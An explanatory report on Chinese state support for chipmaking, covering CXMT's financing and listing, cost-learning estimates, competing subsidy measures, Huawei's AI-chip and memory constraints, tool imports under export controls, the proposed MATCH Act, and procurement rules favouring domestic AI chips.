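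In a reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, CXMT said that private founders first controlled the company, that Hefei's state-asset regulator then held a controlling stake, and that the company now has no controlling owner. The exchange questioned whether Hefei's state capital could still control the company in practice. By the labels used so far, CXMT was state-owned for part of its life and is now at least state-funded.

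Stewart Randall, a consultant, told TechNode (2019) that China's new memory makers might have to sell at a loss to win customers, and that government funding could keep them going. When DRAM prices collapsed in 2023, most of the industry cut output and investment. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was selling its chips for less than they cost to make, yet it raised research spending by more than 80% and kept improving its production technology. It was still losing money in the first quarter of 2025, with a net loss of 2.8 billion yuan.

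Then demand from AI data centres pushed memory prices up. CXMT's revenue rose 156% to 61.8 billion yuan in 2025, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it earned a net profit of 33 billion yuan on revenue of 50.8 billion, according to Caixin's *Big Questions Loom as China’s Memory Chipmakers Prepare Blockbuster IPOs* (2026). According to Wang's *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (2026), about 24.8 billion of the profit belonged to CXMT's own shareholders; the rest belonged to co-investors in its subsidiaries. CXMT's share of the world DRAM market rose from 4% to 8% in under a year, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026).

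It is unclear how much of this is due to the boom and how much to a better factory. CXMT's costs that quarter were about 18 billion yuan, so prices would have had to fall by about 65% to eliminate the profit. That suggests the company would survive an ordinary downturn, though memory prices have fallen steeply before, and some investors told Caixin they doubted the results could last.

The chipmaker CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, selling new shares at 8.66 yuan and raising about 58 billion yuan, roughly twice what it had planned. The shares closed at 49 yuan that day, which valued the company at about 3.28 trillion yuan, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Hefei's government, the largest shareholder group, had an estimated paper profit of 1.16 trillion yuan ($171 billion), according to Caixin's *Chipmaker CXMT Surges 470% in STAR Market Debut* (2026).

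Hefei could not turn that paper profit into cash. The new shares were only about a tenth of the total, and selling a third of the company would push the price down. Before the listing, one Shanghai investment firm valued CXMT at 800 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan. The paper profit implies that Hefei holds at least 35% of the shares, so even at the bottom of that range its stake would be worth about 280 billion yuan, more than four-fifths the size of the Big Fund's third phase.

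City News Service concludes from this that China's advantage lies less in the size of its subsidies than in holding shares for the long term, because the gains can pay for the next investment. Some of this reinvestment has begun. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a CXMT subsidiary took 30% of a new 3.91 billion yuan technology fund, and a fund backed by Shanghai's government took 20%. But CXMT is the best result this approach has produced in chips, and an assessment of the approach has to include the investments that failed.

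### Learning by producing

Covering a factory's losses makes sense only if its costs will fall. In chipmaking they usually do, because engineers find out by trial which settings spoil wafers and which steps they can shorten. Economists call this learning-by-doing. The most detailed recent estimate comes from Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, who used a simple relationship:

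unit cost = k × H^γ

Here H is the factory's accumulated experience, γ is a negative number that sets the speed of learning, and k stands for everything else, such as wages and the type of chip. They estimated γ at about −0.36. Each doubling of experience therefore multiplies unit cost by 2^−0.36, or about 0.78, a learning rate of 22%. After three doublings, unit cost is 0.78³, or about 47%, of its starting level. Their 95% interval for the learning rate is 16% to 28%, which puts cost after three doublings between 38% and 59% of its starting level.

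Suppose that a new factory's chips cost 100 yuan each once it has made 100,000 of them, and that established rivals sell the same chip for 60 yuan:

| Chips made so far | Cost of the next chip | Profit or loss per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 yuan | −40 |
| 200,000 | 78 yuan | −18 |
| 400,000 | 60 yuan | 0 |
| 800,000 | 47 yuan | +13 |

The factory loses about 4.2 million yuan between its 100,000th and 400,000th chips, and recovers that loss only after making about 890,000. If a downturn cuts the market price to 48 yuan before then, the factory stops losing money on each new chip at about 750,000 chips instead of 400,000. A private owner may give up before reaching that point, but a city government willing to wait longer for a return can carry on, as Hefei did in 2023.

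A foundry also learns from others. In the model, its experience is:

H = 1 + its own output of this chip technology + 0.18 × its own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output of this technology

A foundry learns about a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own. But the rest of the world makes so many wafers that a latecomer can still learn a good deal from them before it starts production. If foreign foundries have made 700,000 wafers of some type, a new Chinese foundry begins as though it had made 98,000 itself.

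The researchers suspect that much of this knowledge spreads through customers and suppliers. When TSMC and ASML improve a production step together, for example, ASML can pass the lesson on to its other customers. Foreign investment, patent licences and hiring engineers probably spread knowledge too. The researchers found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

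Export controls can break these links, so a subsidy buys less. Once the foundry above has made 100,000 wafers of its own, borrowed experience brings its total to the equivalent of 198,000. If it cannot draw on foreign experience, its unit costs are about 28% higher. To catch up, it must make another 98,000 wafers, and the state must cover any losses on them.

Isolation makes each yuan of subsidy achieve less, but it also gives the Chinese state a stronger reason to subsidise, because more of what its companies learn stays in China. Export controls cannot remove what those companies learned earlier. CXMT got its files, patents and experienced engineers before the United States restricted memory technology, and it still has them.

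The estimate for foreign learning is the least certain part of this. Goldberg and colleagues used survey data on wafer orders from 2004 to 2019, which excluded memory chips and ended before the tightest controls. They inferred that latecomers learn from abroad largely because latecomers, including China, enter the market at lower prices than the pioneers did. A government that subsidises the first few years of production would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but note that every latecomer in their data shows the pattern. When they assumed that foundries learn only from their own output of each technology, the learning rate fell to 4.5%. At that rate, three doublings of cumulative output would cut costs by just 13%, which would remove much of the case for funding a factory through its losses. Older research on DRAM, which they cite, found learning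 rates of 20–30%, so CXMT's prospects depend less on whether foundries learn from abroad.

### Why measures of the support disagree

Estimates of how much China subsidises its chipmakers range from ordinary to extreme, mostly because researchers count different things. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019) found that 21 large chip companies, four of them Chinese, received over $50 billion in government support between 2014 and 2018. About a third of that support was below-market financing, which was concentrated in China.

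The OECD uses company accounts as the starting point for estimating subsidies. For a loan, it estimates what a private bank would have charged and counts the interest saved as a subsidy. For shares, it estimates the yearly return a private investor would have demanded and counts the shortfall. The results depend on these benchmarks, which nobody can observe.

The OECD's later database covers 525 companies in 15 industries. It put subsidies to chipmakers based in China at nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a long-run world average of just over 2%. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 24/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, uses the same database and gives a figure of over 8% for recent years. These figures exclude government share purchases, the main form of support for a company like CXMT, though the OECD plans to add them.

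Goldberg and colleagues started from government policies. They found 58 policies for the chip industry in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022 and recorded the full value of each. A 10 billion yuan share purchase counts as 10 billion, whatever it earns. The same three transactions therefore look very different under each method:

| What the state does | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2026 | Goldberg and colleagues |
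|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a 1 billion yuan grant | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Lends 10 billion at 2% when a private bank would charge 6% | 0.4 billion a year | 0.4 billion a year | 10 billion, once |
| Buys 10 billion of shares that earn nothing when a private investor would want 10% | 1 billion a year | Nothing | 10 billion, once |

They then compared spending with the size of each economy. For every $1,000 of average annual GDP, South Korea had committed $51 to chip policies and China $42, so they concluded that China is no outlier. Both totals are uncertain, which weakens the comparison. China's $42 implies a total of about $500 billion. Only $47 billion of that is the Big Fund, and the rest comes from a Chinese consultancy's estimate of provincial spending, whose method they could not check. South Korea's total is about $77 billion, of which $72 billion is a single 2021 package,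 the Korean New Deal. If $14 billion of that package went to anything other than chips, South Korea would fall below China. The US CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories comes to only about $2 per $1,000 of GDP, far below China's figure.

Their second method does not rely on government announcements. They compared foundries' estimated costs across countries, after allowing for wages, quality, technology and learning, and treated the unexplained part as a production subsidy. Costs were lower than Taiwan's by 6.3% in China, 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea and 4.3% in the United States. This is better evidence that China was not unusual, but it covers only the average of 2004–2019 and only support that lowers the cost of each wafer. The method would mostly miss money that pays for a building or keeps a loss-making company in business.

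Much of the disagreement over the size of China's support comes from whether it is measured against company sales or GDP. China's chip companies are small relative to its economy, so the same sum can be a large share of their sales and a modest share of GDP. Changes in sales also affect the ratio. Chip companies worldwide received more support in 2024, but their revenue rose 30%, so support fell slightly as a share of sales. Large foreign firms can receive more in dollars while depending on it less, and the OECD's 2019 study found that Samsung and Intel received some of the largest amounts.

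Subsidies are harder to measure when the state buys shares. Suppose a city puts 10 billion yuan into a factory that earns nothing for nine years. The OECD's yearly test records 1 billion yuan of support each year, 9 billion in total. If the stake is worth 30 billion in the tenth year, the city has earned more than the 26 billion that a 10% annual return would have given it, and in hindsight there was no subsidy. Goldberg and colleagues object to the yearly test for this reason, and add that a fund should be judged on all its investments together. Their arithmetic is right, but judging an investment by its outcome can also be misleading. Private investors in 2016 might have refused to invest in CXMT on any terms, in which case the state gave the company something valuable even though the investment later made money.

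A fair comparison would take the same companies, including the failures, add up everything the state put in and got back over the life of each investment, and compare the result with a market return. It would also need reliable figures for provincial spending, but according to the OECD, many Chinese companies that used to list their government grants one by one now publish only a total. The OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025) notes that its approach can still capture local support and cheap state-bank loans that never appear in national budgets.

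The OECD (2026) linked subsidies to 60% of Chinese firms' gains in world market share across all 15 industries. The Chinese researchers Zhu and Guo reject that account in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*.

### What the money failed to buy

City News Service, which admires the Chinese model, concedes that the country's chip drive is "littered with examples" of funds that mispriced risk or propped up businesses that should have failed. It also mentions corruption scandals around some state-backed funds. Managers who invest public money in unfinished technology are unusually hard to supervise, because it can take years to tell a dishonest investment from a merely bad one.

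The OECD attributed $3.14 billion of below-market loans to Tsinghua Unigroup in 2014–18, more than four times as much as to SMIC. The cheap credit let the company grow quickly, but it defaulted on bonds in 2020 and went through a court-led restructuring. As a group, the four Chinese companies in the OECD's sample added assets over 2014–18 while earning lower profit margins than the other 17.

Nobody has published a total for the losses, and the usual measures miss many of them. The OECD's databases cover large companies that publish accounts, so they leave out factories that collapsed before making a chip. This makes state support look smaller and more successful than it was. Hefei's paper profit could outweigh the losses from many failed projects in other cities, but most of that gain belongs to Hefei.

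### How many AI chips the factories make

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese AI chips, and SMIC makes most of Huawei's chips now that TSMC is not allowed to. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, was reportedly below 50% for its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). IFP cited much lower estimates of 5–20% for Ascend chips. These figures may measure different things, since finished AI chips are large and can also fail at later stages.

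Blablová and Rahman argue that yields like these make the chips unviable without state support. For AI chips, the extra cost is probably bearable. Suppose, for illustration, that a 7-nanometre wafer costs SMIC $15,000 and holds 80 processor dies. Each working die then costs about $210 at a 90% yield, about $420 at 45%, and $1,500 at 12.5%. The Ascend 910B sold for around $16,000, so low yields reduce Huawei's profit per chip less than they reduce the number of chips it can make.

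Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 chips in 2025, counting both the 910B and the newer 910C, which joins two dies and is twice as fast. Some in the industry thought it would miss that target. But Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, which would be 600,000 chips if designers delivered about 10 million that year.

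| Year | Ascend chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 | Reported output of the 910B |
| 2025 | 400,000–600,000 | Huawei's target; Epoch AI's 6% share |
| 2026 | 275,000–920,000 | Chips that Chinese-made memory could supply; Epoch AI's ceiling of 4% of Nvidia's compute |

The top figure for 2026 converts that ceiling, about 276,000 B300-equivalents, into 910Cs, counting a B300 as 3.3 times as fast.

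These numbers do not measure SMIC's own production capacity, because part of the output since 2024 uses dies from Huawei's TSMC stockpile, which was large enough for 1 million to 1.45 million 910Cs. SMIC does not publish its 7-nanometre capacity. Assuming the same illustrative 80 dies per wafer, making 275,000 910Cs in a year would take about 1,300 wafers a month at a 45% yield and 4,600 at 12.5%. Either volume is modest for a large foundry, though SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors.

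### Memory sets the limit

High-bandwidth memory is scarcer than processors in China. Huawei would need 8 million to 11.6 million stacks to use all the TSMC-made dies it had stockpiled. IFP projected that CXMT would make 2.2 million stacks in 2026, and at that rate Chinese production would take about four to five years to supply enough.

At the top of the 2026 range, 920,000 chips would need 7.4 million memory stacks, more than 5 million of which would have to come from stockpiles or smugglers. Without those sources, a larger subsidy to SMIC would produce more processors, but they would have no memory.

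The projection is uncertain, since it assumes a 55-fold increase in one year. In May 2026 Caixin still described third-generation high-bandwidth memory as a breakthrough CXMT needed to make. The boom that finally made the company profitable also gives it a reason to go slowly on high-bandwidth memory, because ordinary DRAM sells at very high prices, uses the same wafers and is much easier to make. When Hefei and a few other state investors owned most of CXMT, they could tell it to put AI memory ahead of profit. Since July 2026 it has also had public shareholders, who bought into a company earning record profits from ordinary memory.

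With the proceeds of its listing, CXMT can afford to build lines for both. It still depends on imported lithography machines to equip them.

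## Buying and replacing chipmaking tools

No Chinese company makes lithography machines as good as ASML's, so CXMT cannot spend its new money on a domestic equivalent. ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together supply an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

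For each layer of a chip, a deposition machine lays a thin film, a lithography machine prints the pattern and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Inspection machines then check for defects and check that the new layer lines up with those below. A factory that lacks one kind of machine cannot make up for it with more of another. A 7-nanometre processor goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative Washington think tank.

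Lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking tools to copy. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine has over 100,000 parts and makes its light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. ASML, which makes these machines, gets its lenses and mirrors only from the German company Carl Zeiss, and has told shareholders that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". A state that wants its own equivalent of ASML therefore also has to develop its own supplier of lenses and mirrors. The House committee suspected that Chinese toolmakers were already getting as much state money as they could use.

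Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and simpler. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The controls on each kind of machine differ:

| Machine | Main makers | Controls on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | The Netherlands has blocked sales since 2019 |
| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | ASML | The Netherlands has restricted sales to the whole country since late 2023 |
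| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | ASML | Sellers have needed a Dutch licence since September 2024, but most factories can still buy |
| Etching and deposition | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | The US and Japan restrict models used only for advanced chips; the US also restricts many others if the buyer is on its Entity List |
| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials | The US restricts advanced models, and the Netherlands added its own controls in September 2024 |

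### Buying before the rules arrive

The United States restricted tools for advanced chips in October 2022, but the Netherlands took almost two more years to restrict the older immersion machines. Chinese factories used that time to buy tools. They spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

ASML's accounts show the rise and later decline. The 2022 and 2026 revenue figures below come from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and the 2025 figure comes from Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The 2025 share of immersion machines is a 2024–25 average from ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a US think tank. The other figures come from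 the House committee or are derived from its figures.

| Year | China's share of the five toolmakers' revenue | China's share of ASML's revenue | China's share of ASML's immersion machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25% | 15% (machines only) | 26% |
| 2023 | – | – | 45% |
| 2024 | 39% | 36% | 70% |
| 2025 | – | 29% | Nearly two-thirds |
| 2026 | – | 19% (January–September) | – |

Other toolmakers depended on China even more. China accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). If the five companies had 80–85% of the world market, their sales to China made up 31–33% of world spending on tools that year. China's total share was higher, because Chinese factories also bought from smaller suppliers.

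State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, or about $26 billion. The exact share depends on which companies count as state-owned (CXMT, for example, says it no longer has a controlling owner), but the share of worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled at each toolmaker between 2022 and 2024.

State ownership matters because buying tools before they are needed is expensive for a company that needs a quick return. An immersion machine costs $60–80 million, according to Brown. For a private owner that wants a 10% annual return, leaving a $75 million machine idle for a year costs $7.5 million. Leaving 90 idle for a year would cost $675 million, less than 2% of the Big Fund's third phase, so a state that expects a ban can easily afford to buy early and leave the machines idle.

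The sales figures do not show how many machines stood idle. Many were put to use immediately, since China now makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. The best evidence that buyers were reacting to the rules is that between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i, the best machine they could still get, nearly tripled, while orders for two newer models fell to zero.

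Hindustan Times reports an estimate that China now has at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. That fits Brown's estimate that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025.

This is far more capacity than Huawei needs. A single machine can make at most about 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, according to the American Enterprise Institute. At 92–116 passes per 7-nanometre wafer, 90 machines running half the time could print about a million wafers a year. Huawei was aiming for 1.6 million processor dies in 2026, which would take 50,000 wafers at an illustrative 80 dies per wafer and a 40% yield.

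Most of the machines, however, are in factories that make older chips, and using them for AI chips would mean giving up that production. Huawei would also still be short of memory. So far, buying ahead has mostly given China more ordinary chips and the option of making more advanced ones later.

The value of that option depends on whether imports continue. Brown's team calculated that if China used every immersion machine it already has to make AI chips, it would make roughly a tenth as many as the United States through 2035. If it kept importing machines at the 2024–25 rate, it might approach parity in about ten years. For that to happen, China would also have to replace foreign etching and deposition tools and give priority to AI chips, and American growth would have to slow. Brown favours a ban, but the gap between the two scenarios is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates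 were substantially wrong.

### Making new chips with old machines

An immersion machine can print features for 28-nanometre chips in one exposure. Chinese factories lack EUV machines, so they make 7-nanometre chips by multi-patterning, which exposes the same layer repeatedly. Only the most critical layers need it, but the American Enterprise Institute estimates that it still takes one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. The additional steps also require more deposition and etching machines, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026), so working around the EUV control increases sales of other foreign tools.

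SMIC sold its first 7-nanometre chips in 2022. Four years later, industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, against the usual 80%. SMIC has been developing a 5-nanometre process, which the American Enterprise Institute said would cost 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. State money has therefore paid for one advanced generation at about half the normal yield, while the best foreign factories have moved on to 3 nanometres.

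In December 2024, BIS tried to make multi-patterning harder by restricting software that adapts DUV machines for it. Chinese engineers have reportedly kept writing their own software.

### Which buyer, and whose rules

Most of the remaining controls apply to particular companies, and Chinese buyers can often purchase through another company. CXMT is on a US government list of companies linked to China's military, and four of the five toolmakers count it as a customer. All five sell to its sister company in Beijing, which is not on any such list, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to listed companies fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that Washington had not yet listed rose by about $2 billion. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

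Putting a company on the Entity List does not always stop sales to it. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 but promised to consider most tool licences case by case. Over the next four years, two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 of them and refused 27. The approved tools were probably for older chips, but a factory can switch many of them to making advanced chips.

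Dutch and Japanese companies do not need American permission for most of their sales. In 2024 the three US toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies already on a US list, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. This partly shows that the allies undercut the controls. But when the committee counted every company listed by February 2025, including those listed after the sale, two of the US toolmakers earned 20% of their revenue from them, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19%. Those two US companies relied on the buyers Washington was worried about as much as their foreign competitors did, but made more of their sales before the buyers were listed.

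The allies differ more clearly on servicing. US toolmakers may not service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The two companies keep full-time staff at these factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without these staff.

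A ban on servicing chipmaking tools in China would more likely lower yields and increase idle time than shut factories down, at least at first. The engineers who service ASML's machines there are mostly Chinese, and a factory could hire them as soon as ASML left. Spare parts would be harder to get. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the replacement usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised parts sellers are common in the industry.

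### Chinese-made tools

A country can also get around export controls by making the tools itself. Chinese authorities reportedly require new chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Bernstein estimates, reported by Hindustan Times, put Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic tool market at less than 10% in 2021 and more than 25% in 2026, so the requirement would roughly double their share.

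A requirement to buy half of a new factory's equipment, by value, from Chinese suppliers would also be hard to meet. ASML received nearly $12 billion of the $38 billion that Chinese buyers spent with the five toolmakers in 2024. If lithography takes up about 30% of the factory's equipment budget and all of it has to be imported, Chinese suppliers would need to provide about 70% of everything else to reach half.

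Chinese companies are closest to replacing foreign tools in etching and deposition, the main business of Naura and AMEC, two of China's largest toolmakers. ChinaTalk judged these Chinese machines to be at or near the level advanced chips require, though they may be slower than foreign machines and too few to replace them quickly. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) found that Chinese gains in tools for older chips were already reducing the revenue of Western and Japanese companies.

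State ownership can provide a new toolmaker with customers, which grants do not. A new toolmaker's hardest task is finding a customer willing to risk wafers on an unproven machine. A Shenzhen state investment company owns the toolmaker SiCarrier and the chip factories SwaySure and Pengxinxu, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. It can therefore supply SiCarrier with a customer from among its own factories. SiCarrier also raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary.

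China is far behind in lithography. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of capital, had begun producing immersion machines (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*). The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Twenty machines would be less than a quarter of what China imported each year in 2024 and 2025. The source also said that Aishengna's machines were far from matching ASML's and needed more testing.

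Forecasters disagree about when China will have commercial-scale immersion lithography. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, put it in the mid-2030s, as *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports. The bank UBS expected volume production within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The difference is smaller than the dates suggest, because AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates when China will have machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips, and the first Chinese machines may be used mainly for older types of chip. News of Aishengna's production, which came a month after the AI Futures forecast, makes the earlier dates somewhat more plausible, but Aishengna has yet to show that its machines stay accurate over thousands of wafers,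 as a factory needs.

China is even further from producing its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype but was years from production. UBS did not expect China to match ASML's EUV machines this decade. Chinese media had claimed that Huawei would start trial production in 2025, but according to Tom's Hardware, no primary source confirmed this. Researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed making EUV light with a particle accelerator 100–150 metres in circumference, but this remains an academic project.

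### Do the controls create the competitors?

Toolmakers argue that export controls hurt them by cutting the sales that pay for research and by giving Chinese rivals a protected market. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that further restrictions would speed up Chinese competitors' progress.

The research argument is weak while demand for chips exceeds supply. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out, customers would build the factories elsewhere and the outlook for 2030 would not change much. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen by almost half from its 2024 level, and TrendForce still described the company's orders as secure. The argument would be stronger in a slump, when state-backed buyers may be the only ones still ordering.

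Supporters of controls answer the argument about rivals by noting that China planned to make its own tools years before the broad restrictions. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese-made immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. It also set a target of 50% for Chinese-made equipment in 90–32-nanometre production before 2020, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

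That reply shows that China already wanted to replace foreign tools, but it doesn't explain why replacement sped up. In 2020, the year the 50% target fell due, Chinese toolmakers had only 6% of their home market across all kinds of equipment. Their share rose to 14% by 2023 and to over a quarter by 2026. The plan existed throughout, but sales rose sharply after Washington began to restrict Chinese chipmakers. A factory manager who can buy from Applied Materials has little reason to try an untested Chinese machine, and controls can rule out buying from Applied Materials. So the foreign toolmakers are probably right that controls sped up replacement in etching and deposition, where Chinese substitutes were nearly ready. Their case is weaker in lithography. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, which gave it a strong incentive to build its own, but it has only a prototype.

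### The MATCH Act

The main proposal in Washington is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. It would restrict sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, as well as the sale and servicing of tools for factories tied to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and other listed companies. It would also write existing tool controls into law, so that no president could trade them away in a deal with Beijing. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, with a possible 90-day extension. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines, which contain US technology.

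The U.S. House version of the *MATCH Act* (2026) also names the Chinese toolmakers SMEE, Kingsemi and Hwatsing, and declares that companies like them should not benefit from American or allied components. Withholding components might slow China's replacement of foreign tools more than a ban on finished machines would, because a Chinese lithography machine needs lenses and lasers that few companies can make.

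The Dutch government objects to the method more than the aim. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Zeiss and Trumpf, which both supply ASML, are German. European governments have resisted such pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered the European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told them to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months.

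Hindustan Times objected that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, they might pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local engineers and take the machines apart to learn from them. A broad ban would also reduce the supply of ordinary chips for cars and electronics.

Congress has moved closer to passing the MATCH Act anyway. By 4 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on this one. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that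 opposes the measure.

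## Guaranteed demand for Chinese chips

Chinese chip designers, like Chinese toolmakers, have trouble finding customers because few buyers want to rely on an unproven product when they can get a better foreign one. The Chinese state addresses this by deciding what public money may buy and by lowering the cost of using domestic chips. In 2026 it also held back imports of American chips that the United States was willing to sell.

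### What a buyer gives up

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Nvidia's H200 provides about 16% more processing speed and 32% more memory bandwidth per dollar than Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese chip. The software gap is harder to quantify. Most developers have written their programs for Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei's equivalent is prone to hard-to-fix faults, especially in large clusters.

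Suppose a company needs computing power that would cost $10 million in H200s. The same amount in 910Cs costs about $11.6 million, and rewriting the company's software might cost another $1 million (an illustrative figure), so choosing the 910C would cost about $2.6 million more. Beijing pays some of these extra costs itself and leaves companies to pay others by forbidding them to buy H200s.

### Rules on what public money can buy

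By August 2025 officials had reportedly told publicly owned data centres to get more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers, as Martindale wrote in *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers*. The order seems to have extended a Shanghai guideline to the rest of the country.

In November 2025 Reuters reported a much stricter rule (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). New data centre projects that had received any state funds could use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The guidance also affected private companies. One that had taken state funds for a data centre in the north-west, where it planned to use Nvidia chips, put the project on hold before construction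 began.

The order could affect most data centres in China, since most have received some state funding. A Reuters review of government tenders found over $100 billion of such funding for AI data centres since 2021. But the two sources did not name the regulators behind it, and it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide.

In late 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added AI processors from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies to its Xinchuang ("IT innovation") list of approved suppliers, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Al Jazeera. The list guides purchasing by ministries, public institutions and state-owned companies, which spend billions of dollars a year on information technology. Officials had urged these bodies to support Chinese chipmakers before, but never in writing. Earlier versions of the list named substitutes for AMD and Intel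 processors and for Microsoft Windows, and government offices, schools and hospitals have since been phasing out the foreign products.

In May 2026 China's technology security bodies also certified nine AI chips from seven companies for state procurement, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. The seven included Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, but not Cambricon, even though the ministry had put it on the Xinchuang list a few months earlier.

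A plan reported in June 2026 would apply the same principle on a larger scale. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, was drafting a plan for a network of data centres that would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. State-owned companies such as China Mobile would run most of the sites, and at least 80% of the technology would have to be Chinese. If half the budget went on technology, at least $24 billion a year or so would go to Chinese suppliers. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. At $16,000 each, roughly the price of an Ascend 910B, a full year of shipments at that rate would be worth about $18 billion, so the plan could absorb more than Huawei's whole output.

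### Cheaper power, vouchers and shares

A ban raises the buyer's running costs, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Al Jazeera reported that by December 2025 the state was cutting power bills by about half at some of the country's largest data centres, to help companies such as Alibaba and Tencent pay for the extra electricity. On IFP's figures, the extra energy Huawei's largest system needs would add about 15% to the cost of a cluster at full power prices, but only 2.5% at half price.

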